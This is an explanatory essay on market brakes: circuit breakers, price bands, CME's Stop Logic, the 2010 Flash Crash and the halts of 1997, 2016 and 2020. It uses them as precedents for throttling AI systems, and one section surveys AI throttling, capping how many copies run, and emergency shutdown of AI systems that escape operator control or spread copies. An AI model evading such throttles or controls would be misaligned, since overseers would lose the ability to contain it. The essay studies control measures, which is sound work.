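# Stock market circuit breakers and trading speed bumps as precedents for AI throttling

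## What are market brakes, and what would throttling AI mean?

Market brakes are rules that slow or temporarily halt trading on an exchange. The best known is the circuit breaker, which halts a whole market for a set time after a steep fall. US exchanges adopted it in 1988, the year after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 20 percent in a day and the trading systems nearly broke down (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). Later brakes were designed for single stocks, particular kinds of trader, or the speed of trading. AI safety researchers now propose similar brakes for AI systems, which would slow them or cap how many run when a full shutdown would do too much damage. The comparison makes sense only if one knows that exchange brakes act mostly on computers trading with other computers.

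### Orders, market makers and liquidity

Most shares and stock futures trade through an electronic order book. Each order specifies a direction (buy or sell), a quantity and a limit price. Hasbrouck's (2015) New York University lecture notes give the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares at up to $27 each. The exchange's computer looks for a waiting sell order at $27 or less. If it finds one, the two orders trade immediately. If not, the new order joins the book and waits. The computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so when several traders react to the same news at once, the one whose message arrives first gets the trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) base their argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* on this sequential processing.

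A market maker is a trader who keeps both a buy order and a sell order in the book, say at $99.99 and $100.01, and earns the two cents between them. If the price suddenly jumps, a faster trader may trade against the market maker's old quotes before they can be withdrawn. Budish and colleagues call this sniping. Market makers cover that risk by widening the gap between their two prices and offering smaller quantities.

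Their willingness to quote is a large part of liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Liquidity shrinks when prices swing. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* covers April 2025, when new US tariffs shook the markets. The quantity waiting at the best prices for S&P 500 futures dropped by 68 percent in a week, even as volume on 7 April ran at about twice its recent average. Trading $59 million of futures within one second moved the price by 0.054 percent, up from 0.021 percent three weeks earlier. CME Group, which runs the exchange and has an interest in the answer, concludes that liquidity had become more expensive but had not vanished, because market makers were refreshing their quotes faster. The price figures support that conclusion, but they also show that the cost of a large sale more than doubled in three weeks.

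### Futures, program trading and speed

A stock-index future is a contract on the value of an index at a later date. When it expires, it is worth the same as the index, so its price cannot move far from the prices of the shares in the index. Index arbitrage keeps the two close. If the future becomes cheap relative to the shares, traders buy the future, sell the shares and profit from the difference. Dean Furbush, an economist writing for Econlib, compares the two prices to those of root beer sold by the can and by the six-pack.

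The same trade carries selling from one market into the other. On 16 October 1987, the Friday before the crash, investors sold futures to protect themselves against falling share prices. Futures prices fell below share prices, and arbitrage traders reportedly bought futures and sold shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the New York Stock Exchange. A shortage of liquidity can also spread this way, according to *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (2019), a study of S&P 500 futures and funds for the US Office of Financial Research.

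Index arbitrage is one form of program trading, the trading of many stocks at once, usually with a computer's help. The New York exchange defined it as trading fifteen or more stocks worth over $1 million together. Another form, portfolio insurance, mattered more in 1987. Investors used it to protect themselves against a falling market. They followed models to reduce their exposure to stocks as prices fell, usually by selling futures, which was cheaper than selling the shares themselves.

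High-frequency trading came later. *High Frequency Trading* (Miller and Shorter, 2016), a report for the US Congress, describes it as trading by computers within microseconds or milliseconds, and notes that it has no universal or legal definition. The firms that do it make markets, profit from price differences between markets, and trade against quotes that others are slow to update, all of which reward the fastest firm. In 2010 one company finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues found that a typical price gap between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the fund tracking the same index in New York lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005, about a quarter of the time a blink takes, and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

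Fast computers can help markets. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) argues that automation made trading much cheaper, and that computers mostly supplied liquidity or moved it between markets in the 2008 financial crisis, whereas in 1987 they had used it up. Knight Capital, an automated trading firm, commissioned the paper. The paper also warned that no market-wide system could deal with a computer-generated meltdown in real time. It is dated 23 February 2010, ten weeks before the Flash Crash, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

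### How a cascade runs

An automated cascade is a loop in which each machine's reaction becomes another machine's signal, and it can happen even when no machine is faulty. Suppose a fund that tracks the whole market trades at $100, and buyers are waiting to buy 1,000 shares at each whole dollar from $100 down. Three firms run selling programs without knowing about one another. An investor who needs cash then sells 3,000 shares.

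| Seller | Selling rule | Shares sold | Sale prices | Last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | None | 3,000 | $100, $99, $98 | $98 |
| Program A | Sell if the price reaches $98 | 2,000 | $97, $96 | $96 |
| Program B | Sell if the price reaches $96 | 2,000 | $95, $94 | $94 |
| Program C | Sell if the price reaches $94 | 2,000 | $93, $92 | $92 |

The investor's sale alone would have lowered the fund's price by 2 percent. With the programs selling too, the price falls 8 percent, even though no news about any company has arrived in the meantime. If market makers become frightened after program A sells and halve the quantity they will buy at each price, the last sale happens at $88.

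If mechanical selling pushes a fund worth $98 down to $92, bargain hunters should step in and stop the slide. Furbush raises this objection about portfolio insurance, but it holds only if buyers notice in time and have the money and nerve to buy while the price is still dropping. Much of the case for a pause is that machines can sell faster than other people can work out what is going on. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the MIT finance professor Hui Chen describes the regulators' aim after 1987 as letting everybody "take a deep breath and gather some information". Chen's own research suggests that a badly designed halt can make prices swing more.

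How much of the 1987 crash was a cascade is still disputed. Portfolio insurers, who sold by rule, made roughly 40 percent of the futures sales on 19 October that did not come from market makers. But the futures regulator, in CFTC (1988), doubted that futures selling and arbitrage had fed each other in a spiral, and thought the theory described at most a brief technical adjustment between the two markets. Furbush, in a study for the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that share prices did not fall fastest in the five-minute intervals when program trading was heaviest. This is decent evidence against blaming arbitrage programs for the steepest falls, but weaker evidence about portfolio insurance, much of which went through the futures market. The loop in the table is a real possibility, but a steep fall in a heavily computerized market does not prove that one occurred.

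### Five kinds of brake

Exchanges and regulators have built brakes that act at five different points:

- On the whole market, a circuit breaker stops all US stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*.
- On one stock, a price band forbids trades too far from the recent average price (5 percent either way for most large companies), and the US version, Limit Up-Limit Down, pauses the stock for five minutes if the price sticks at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.
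- On one kind of trader, a curb holds back program trades while everyone else carries on, as when New York's Rule 80A, described in Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 19.2 Percent of NYSE Volume During April 24-28*, let index arbitrage programs trade only in a steadying direction once the Dow Jones average had moved 200 points from the previous close.
- On the speed of messages, a speed bump adds a deliberate delay, often a tiny fraction of a second, to what traders send to the exchange or receive from it.
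- On one firm, automatic checks reject orders that are too large, beyond the firm's credit or far from the market price, as Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* sets out, and a kill switch cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones.

These brakes would affect the cascade in the table very differently. A circuit breaker at 7 percent stops trading at $93, after all three programs have fired, and prevents only the last dollar of the decline. A price band with its floor at $95 blocks the second half of program B's sale, so the price never reaches $94 and program C never starts. A curb on program trades after a 2 percent fall stops all three programs and leaves the price at $98. A limit of 3,000 shares per order has no effect, because neither the investor nor any of the programs exceeds it. A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't cancel any sales, and helps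 only if new buyers can arrive in that time.

### What throttling an AI system means

AI throttling means that an operator reduces or caps how fast AI systems produce output, how many copies run, or how often they act, without switching them off.

Output speed is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model generates per second. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton treat a model's capability as both the quality of its output and the amount it produces in a given time. They simulated a data-centre chip and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran routines typical of language models. Making one shared memory store eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80 percent in the phase where a model generates its answer, so generation that took an hour would take five. An operator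 could accept the wait, which in their words "buys time for investigation", or regain the original speed by switching to a weaker model. The result comes from a simulator, so it shows that such a control is plausible, but not that any chip on sale has one.

The number of copies matters because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. If each copy runs at half the speed but there are twice as many copies, the total output stays the same. A speed limit therefore does little to limit the combined output of a large group of systems without a cap on copies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests monitoring how quickly existing AI agents create new ones, and strictly limiting computing resources when the rate passes a threshold. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions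 towards a goal.

A cap on the rate of actions limits how often a model can run programs, send messages or make payments, but doesn't restrict its reasoning. Such caps are already common. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google's cloud service limits customers to 1,000 code executions a minute in each region. Google may well have set that quota to share out its machines rather than for safety, but it restricts actions in the same way.

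Shutdown differs from throttling because the system, and whatever depends on it, stops working altogether. Ansari describes three escalating steps in the usage policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: throttling a customer's access, suspending it, and terminating it. Only the first is throttling. A short pause that ends by itself falls between throttling and shutdown, much as a 15-minute trading halt differs from closing the exchange. Ma and Forzani want a finer control partly because turning off a whole chip also stops the harmless work on it.

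The most extreme measures are emergency responses to an AI system that its operators no longer control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown technically fairly simple if the system is confined to data centres, but much harder if copies have spread to consumer machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure as nearly certain to cause catastrophic harm, so that only a still greater threat could justify it. The risk of such harm makes a milder response attractive, provided that it works early enough.

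People compare AI throttling with market brakes because exchanges have already had to slow large numbers of automated systems that react to one another faster than any person can follow. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly draw on this precedent. They warn of flash crashes among AI agents that trade, and propose circuit breakers that start by limiting the fastest agents and end by pausing all non-essential activity. Exchanges also have almost forty years of experience with such rules, including some that failed, while AI developers have hardly begun to use them.

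## What stopped the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On 6 May 2010 the broad US stock market fell 5 to 6 percent in four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained either move. At the low point, the Chicago exchange that runs the main S&P 500 future stopped trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to climb almost as soon as trading resumed. That timing makes this the obvious case to cite for a short pause ending a fast crash, but the pause may not fully explain the recovery, because other things changed at about the same moment and some of the most absurd trades in single stocks came minutes later.

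### From 2:32 to 3:08

The main record is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff at the CFTC, the futures regulator, wrote with staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission and released on 30 September 2010.

Markets were nervous before the crash. The Greek debt crisis had turned violent in Athens the day before, as CME Group noted in its account of the incident, and US shares had opened weak. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are CME Group's S&P 500 futures, to protect shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. A program was set to sell them at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

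A rule that ties sales to trading volume is flawed because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If nervous traders then resell the same contracts to one another and volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers.

High-frequency traders and arbitrage traders bought some of the futures contracts at first. The arbitrage traders offset their purchases by selling shares in New York, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Many of them sold SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares and trades like a share. The high-frequency firms then began trading contracts among themselves. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their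 combined holdings.

The table combines times from the joint report and from *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a millisecond-by-millisecond study of the order book.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| About 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:44:27 | Futures and SPY prices come apart |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders cover fewer than 1,050 futures contracts, under 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day; the exchange pauses trading |
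| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes and the price soon turns up |
| 2:49 | Accenture, a consulting company, trades at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture trades at $39.51 |
| About 2:55 | SPY orders again respond to futures prices in the usual way |
| 3:08 | Futures are nearly back to their level before the drop |

### How the five-second pause worked

The pause came from Stop Logic, an automatic control that CME Group had built to contain cascades of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a given level, so stop orders can set one another off, like the three programs in the earlier example.

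Stop Logic pauses trading before a chain of stop orders can carry the price outside a set range, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017), a different paper with the same main title. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points either way, roughly 0.6 percent at that day's prices. During the pause, called a "reserve state", traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. After five seconds (up to 20 for some other contracts), the market reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

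Stop Logic was triggered when the E-mini's next move would have been a plunge through a nearly empty order book. The E-mini had already lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes without triggering it, because the price had fallen in steps, with some buyer at each. The market-wide circuit breaker did depend on the size of the fall, but under the rules of the time, only a 20 percent drop in the Dow Jones average could halt trading after 2:30 p.m. The Dow lost about 9 percent at its worst, so the circuit breaker was never triggered.

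The 2010 pause ended after a fixed five seconds. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a related brake that also checks the price before trading resumes. If the likely reopening price is still outside a widened range, the market stays in reserve for another interval, up to a maximum number of tries. This check matters when buyers might not return within five seconds. On 6 May they did return, and the E-mini did not revisit the low of 1,056 it had touched by 2:45:28.

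### Single stocks kept trading

Individual stocks had no comparable pause that applied everywhere they traded. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., after the futures pause had ended, and at one cent three minutes later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. Such prices were possible because many market makers had withdrawn, leaving only placeholder quotes at prices where they never expected to trade. A sell order with no minimum price will trade against a bid of one cent if no better bid exists. Many of the sell orders were stop orders from small investors that the fall had triggered.

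That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel these trades. This repaired much of the damage, but the cutoff was arbitrary. An investor who had sold at 61 percent below the earlier price got the shares back, while one who had sold at 59 percent below did not. Cancellation may also discourage traders from buying during a crash, since a trader who buys and quickly resells can have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares. Regulators later adopted price bands to prevent such trades.

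### What a brake had to interrupt

The joint report attributes the crash to a large sell order, executed without regard to price, in a market where buyers were already scarce. Nanex, a market data company, objected that the seller had never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the seller's trading records and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. This answers Nanex's objection fairly well. Aldrich and colleagues also found the official account consistent with the order-book data, and in their simulation a sale of this kind produced a crash without any bad news.

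If the official account is right, the loop between volume and selling needed to be interrupted, and Stop Logic barely affected it. Its five-second pause removed only a twelfth of a one-minute volume count, and the program kept selling afterward. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 as the market rose, finishing at about 2:51. A price limit inside the program would have been a more direct remedy.

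To study the other side of those trades, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of over 15,000 accounts to pick out traders who bought and sold all day while holding little. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net on any of the four days studied, less than a tenth of the 75,000-contract order. As prices fell, the usual relation between price changes and changes in holdings shifted for the market makers, but not detectably for the high-frequency traders.

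Even so, the fast firms were not harmless. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price dropped further. Their normal trading also disadvantaged slower traders. In the three days before the crash, they did 34 percent of the buying that took sellers' waiting offers, but 58 percent of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. The statistical test covers the whole decline, which began at 2:32 and lasted more than 13 minutes, so it could miss a change confined to the last few seconds. But if the result is right, a brake triggered by abnormal machine behaviour would have been useless here, because ordinary behaviour was enough to do damage once the order was too large for the firms on the other side.

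Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts during the decline than long-term buyers bought. A mixed group of traders bought most of the difference. This group probably included many arbitrage traders, who could hold more futures because they were selling shares at the same time. This fits *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), which emphasizes a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrage normally connects a large seller in one market to buyers in all the others. When arbitrage fails, the seller can sell only to buyers in its own market. Arbitrage broke down at 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, so the pause did not cause the breakdown.

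Aldrich and colleagues plausibly suggest that arbitrage traders who buy futures and sell SPY in a one-way market build up large positions at both exchanges, until they reach the limits set by the clearing firms that guarantee their trades. A five-second pause doesn't raise those limits. If so, the brake had to hold the market until new money arrived, which took minutes.

CFTC (2015) later accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about the market. His program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the visible E-mini book at once, each one price step from the next. Sarao pleaded guilty to criminal charges in November 2016. In the civil case, he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme order-book imbalance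 on days that included 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

Sarao's admission establishes that he spoofed, but not that his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues measured how prices moved after changes in the order book on 34 days. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the depths where Sarao usually placed his orders was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds, while prices fell about 500 basis points in the crash. An average over mostly calm days can't rule out a larger effect in a fragile market, and they concede that some programs might have treated the deep orders as a warning and left the market. But the gap is large enough to make Sarao a poor candidate for the main cause. If the fake orders had caused the crash, the remedy would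 have been to catch them before anyone reacted, and a pause triggered by prices would have come too late.

### Did the pause end the crash?

CME Group argued in testimony that Stop Logic helped. Its best evidence is that the E-mini and the equivalent instrument in the stock market moved almost in step until Stop Logic was triggered, when the E-mini stopped falling but the stock market continued its steep decline. This comparison is the closest thing to a control group for that afternoon. CME Group was praising its own product, but nobody disputes the timing.

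It is also plausible that the pause stopped the fall. With fewer than 1,050 contracts on the buyers' side, even a modest sale could have moved the price a long way. During the pause, buyers could add orders without sales using them up, and the auction then matched the accumulated orders. The price turned because others had become more willing to buy, not because the big seller had finished, since more than half of its selling program was still to come.

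The pause may not have caused the rebound. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, reported that the rapidly falling prices themselves drew buyers in. Stop Logic triggers when prices are most stretched and buyers scarcest, so some rebound would be expected even if the pause had no effect. The fact that the pause came at the day's low is also weaker evidence than it seems. The pause blocks the next sale at a lower price, so if prices then recover for any reason, the last trade before the pause becomes the low.

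CME Group's comparison is less convincing when extended by a few minutes. SPY had no such pause, yet it recovered faster than the E-mini, according to an INSEAD Knowledge summary of Menkveld and Yueshen's work. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, buyers of SPY paid a premium over the future that reached five index points or more. Waddell & Reed's program was still selling, which helps explain why the E-mini lagged. Accenture also rose from one cent to $39.51 within about a minute without a pause, although the futures market had turned by then, which may have encouraged buyers.

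Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery in the data feeds. At about the time the crash started, reports of some SPY trades began to reach the public record late, mixing old prices with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders who no longer trusted the feed may have withdrawn, then returned once they could tell which prices were stale. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites a model by Cespa and Foucault that supports this explanation, in which less informative prices reduce liquidity, which makes prices even less informative. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the feed to be corrected.

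The pause may have done some harm. Before it, SPY orders on Nasdaq reliably adjusted 7 to 8 milliseconds after a move in the E-mini. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause. Either the connections had failed or firms had chosen to stop coordinating across markets. IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, had already suggested that the pause might have cut the link between futures and shares.

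It is reasonable to credit Stop Logic with preventing an immediate further plunge in the E-mini, because the order book was nearly empty and the pause blocked orders that would have exhausted it. The pause plausibly also turned the market around, but one afternoon can't establish that, and it did not protect single stocks. If it did turn the market, it did so mainly by giving programs time to replace their orders, since five seconds is hardly enough for a person to find out what is happening, let alone raise money. CME Group (2010) concluded that every US stock market needed uniform price limits and a similar pause. The evidence for covering all the linked markets is stronger than the evidence for a five-second pause, because the worst prices of the day appeared where no pause applied.

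## Does halting the whole market calm a panic?

The market-wide circuit breaker played no part in the Flash Crash, and it has had mixed results when exchanges have used it. A halt gives people time to check prices and find buyers, which helps most when the trading system is failing. When bad news caused the fall, prices have kept falling after the halt about as often as they have recovered. Where a second threshold was close to the first and would end trading for the day, prices fell to it within minutes of reopening.

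### From the 1987 crash to today's thresholds

The original argument for halts was about keeping the market's trading systems working. On 19 October 1987, reports of prices and trades ran late all day. By midday on 20 October, there were so many more sell orders than buy orders that trading stopped in one stock after another. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without consulting each other, and rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee trades, were in trouble. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, describes that day as a near shutdown.

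In the Brady report of January 1988, a presidential task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady described these stoppages as improvised circuit breakers, and preferred planned ones to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". On this view, trading will stop anyway in a bad enough crash, and a rule makes the stop orderly and simultaneous across markets. The aim was never to stop prices from falling, and when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the first rule, it said that halts would not keep the market from reaching new price levels.

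The 1988 rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 19 percent). The Working Group had expected quarterly reviews, but the exchanges left the thresholds unchanged for more than eight years while the Dow climbed. By July 1996 the thresholds equaled falls of 4.5 and 7 percent. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, and the first halt came that October. In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

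Those levels were too high to trigger a halt in the Flash Crash, so in 2012 the exchanges adopted the current ones and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the stock exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, compares this history to a pendulum.

| S&P 500 fall from the previous close | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
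|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | Another 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. If the index rises after a 7 percent halt and then falls past the 7 percent mark again, trading continues unless the decline reaches 13 percent. When a halt ends, each stock reopens with an auction on its home exchange.

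The late-afternoon exception protects the close, because investors with options and other derivatives need to adjust their positions before trading ends at 4 p.m. A halt that began at 3:24 would leave 21 minutes of trading, while one that began at 3:50 would leave none. The drawback is that only a 20 percent fall can halt the market in the last 35 minutes. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 started falling again during those minutes and closed 12 percent down. Trading would have continued even if the index had fallen through 13 percent.

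Unlike thresholds set in points, percentage thresholds adjust as the market rises or falls, but the right percentage can still change. When the exchanges applied to make the 2012 rule permanent, the SEC (2022) asked for comments on their testing plan, which did not include ongoing checks of whether the design was still appropriate.

### How a halt could bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, give the best-known theoretical case for halting. In a fast, crowded market, a buyer doesn't know the price at which an order will go through. The last reported price may be $94, but by the time the order arrives the price may be $90 or $97. They call this transactional risk. It deters people who think shares are cheap, so market makers are almost the only buyers left. The price then falls further, and the uncertainty grows.

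A halt can break this circle. While trading is stopped, the exchange can show how many shares people want to sell and at roughly what price, and buyers can commit to a reopening auction where everyone trades at one price.

Whether a halt calms a panic depends on why buyers are missing. If they are staying away because they can't tell what price they would pay, a pause and an auction should bring them in. If they think shares are too expensive, they will still wait for a lower price after the halt.

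### How a halt could speed up selling

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, considers a trader who would rather spread a large order over time to avoid moving the price. If the market might close before the order is complete, the trader executes more of it now. That pushes the price towards the threshold and makes a halt more likely, which is known as the magnet effect.

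Suppose an index fund closed yesterday at $100 and has fallen to $96 today. The exchange halts trading if the fund's price touches $93. Buyers want 1,000 shares at each whole dollar from $95 down. Four pension funds each need to sell 1,000 shares this afternoon.

1. With no halt rule, the pension funds sell one at a time. Each sale uses up the buyers at $95, and new buyers take their place before the next sale. The price stays at $95.
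2. With the rule, each manager sees that the threshold is only three dollars away, and that a halt would leave the pension fund holding shares it needs to sell.
3. All four managers therefore send their orders at once. The first order sells at $95, the second at $94 and the third at $93, which triggers the halt.
4. The fourth pension fund is stuck with its shares. Its manager will try to sell sooner next time.

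The pension funds wanted to sell 4,000 shares in both cases. Only the timing of the sales changed, and the managers' fear of a halt caused the halt.

The example favors the rule by assuming that it doesn't affect buyers. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about how shares will do. Anyone who holds shares when trading stops can't react to news until trading restarts, so holding them becomes riskier as a halt approaches. As Vereckey explains, the price must then drop far enough to attract someone willing to take that risk. In the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers prices and makes them swing more as the threshold nears. In the example, if nervous buyers wanted only 500 shares at each price, the second pension fund's order would already push the price down to $93.

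This mechanism is not specific to shares. It requires a threshold that people can see approaching, something they want to finish before it is reached, and a disadvantage for anyone who hasn't finished when the halt begins. That disadvantage is small if the halt lasts 15 minutes and much larger if it lasts until the next morning.

### Two markets that reopened and then shut for the day

On 27 October 1997 the Dow hit the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., down 4.5 percent, and trading halted until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had fallen to the 550-point threshold, down about 7 percent, which triggered a one-hour halt. Because the market closed at 4 p.m., trading did not resume that day.

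Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that S&P 500 stocks fell 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10 percent a minute between the two halts. They found no clear magnet effect at the first threshold. The Dow had come within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points. They thought the second threshold probably had some effect, because investors knew that reaching it would end the day's trading.

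Even the second result is uncertain. The market fell fastest around 3:12 to 3:14 and again around 3:24, but the fall slowed just before 3:30, when a magnet effect should be strongest. A market that is already falling can also fall faster for other reasons.

The first halt was a fair test of Greenwald and Stein's argument, and it didn't bring buyers in. Most traders told the staff that they had just waited for trading to resume. They didn't need to check their credit or reassess the market, and there was no surge in new orders. The staff concluded that the halt had been unnecessary because the trading systems were keeping up. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6 percent, then recovered to finish the day up 4.7 percent.

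China introduced a harsher market-wide halt in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, and the market closed for the day if the index fell 7 percent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 7 percent threshold about seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January, it reached that threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

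Weak economic figures and a falling currency had already unsettled Chinese investors, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the rule. But news alone doesn't easily explain why the last two percentage points of the fall took seven minutes on the first day and two minutes on the second. By 7 January investors had seen that they had only a few minutes to sell after the first halt before being locked in overnight.

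The statistical evidence is less dramatic. Jian and colleagues (2020) studied Chinese index futures and found that neither volatility nor the chance of a fall rose significantly near the threshold, but sudden price jumps became more common. This account of their results comes from Kim (2026), *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers*, a master's thesis at the Korean university KAIST.

### The four US halts of March 2020

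The 2012 thresholds went unused until the pandemic, when US exchanges halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 percent level.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0 percent down | 7.6 percent down |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6 percent down | 9.5 percent down |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2 percent down | 12 percent down |
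| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8 percent down | 5.2 percent down |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, which administer the rule, with advisers from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu.

There is good evidence that the procedure worked. All of the more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The one gap was in futures, which staff at CME Group had to stop by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days. The procedure was still a large improvement on the uncoordinated closures of 1987, and roughly what the Brady report had asked for.

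The evidence of calming is weaker. The group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next and found that the movement subsided after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually volatile and then settle even without a halt. The group had no similar days without a halt for comparison. It also concluded that later volatility was near its level in January 2020, before the turmoil, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. Volatility in ordinary stocks settled at the level of the surrounding weeks, which were among the most turbulent in years.

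The group also rejected the magnet effect, because prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. This doesn't answer the theory, which is about what happens as prices approach a threshold, not what happens after it. Better evidence against it comes from 11 March, when the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent and turned back before reaching 7. But on the other four days since 2013 when the index had fallen 6 percent, it went on to 7, and five days are too few to settle the matter either way.

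Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, a global industry group, looked more closely at the moments before the halts, using records of individual trades and quotes. They compared stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. According to Global Trading, a trade magazine, they found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before trading stopped. This is evidence against a rush to sell, but it counts less against Chen and colleagues' version, in which buyers lower their bids and the price drops without any rush.

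Chen reads March 2020 differently. The researchers saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 neared the threshold, and Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The exchanges also found the market in working order, but they concluded from this that the halts did no harm. Deciding between these views would require knowing how the same days would have gone without halts.

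Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their 5 percent limit and could trade no lower, so investors came to the opening without a reliable indication of how far shares would fall. On 16 March the index was down 7 percent one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had held their opening auctions. In response, CME Group has widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. It also reopens futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before shares, to show buyers a price forming, the kind of information Greenwald and Stein thought a halt should provide.

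### Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has tested the rule far more often. Its exchange halts a market for 20 minutes when the index has been down at least 8 percent for a full minute, and again at 15 percent. At 20 percent, it closes the market for the day. After each 20-minute halt, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and matches them at a single price (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026), so continuous trading stops for a total of half an hour. The 8 and 15 percent halts don't apply in the last 40 minutes of the trading day.

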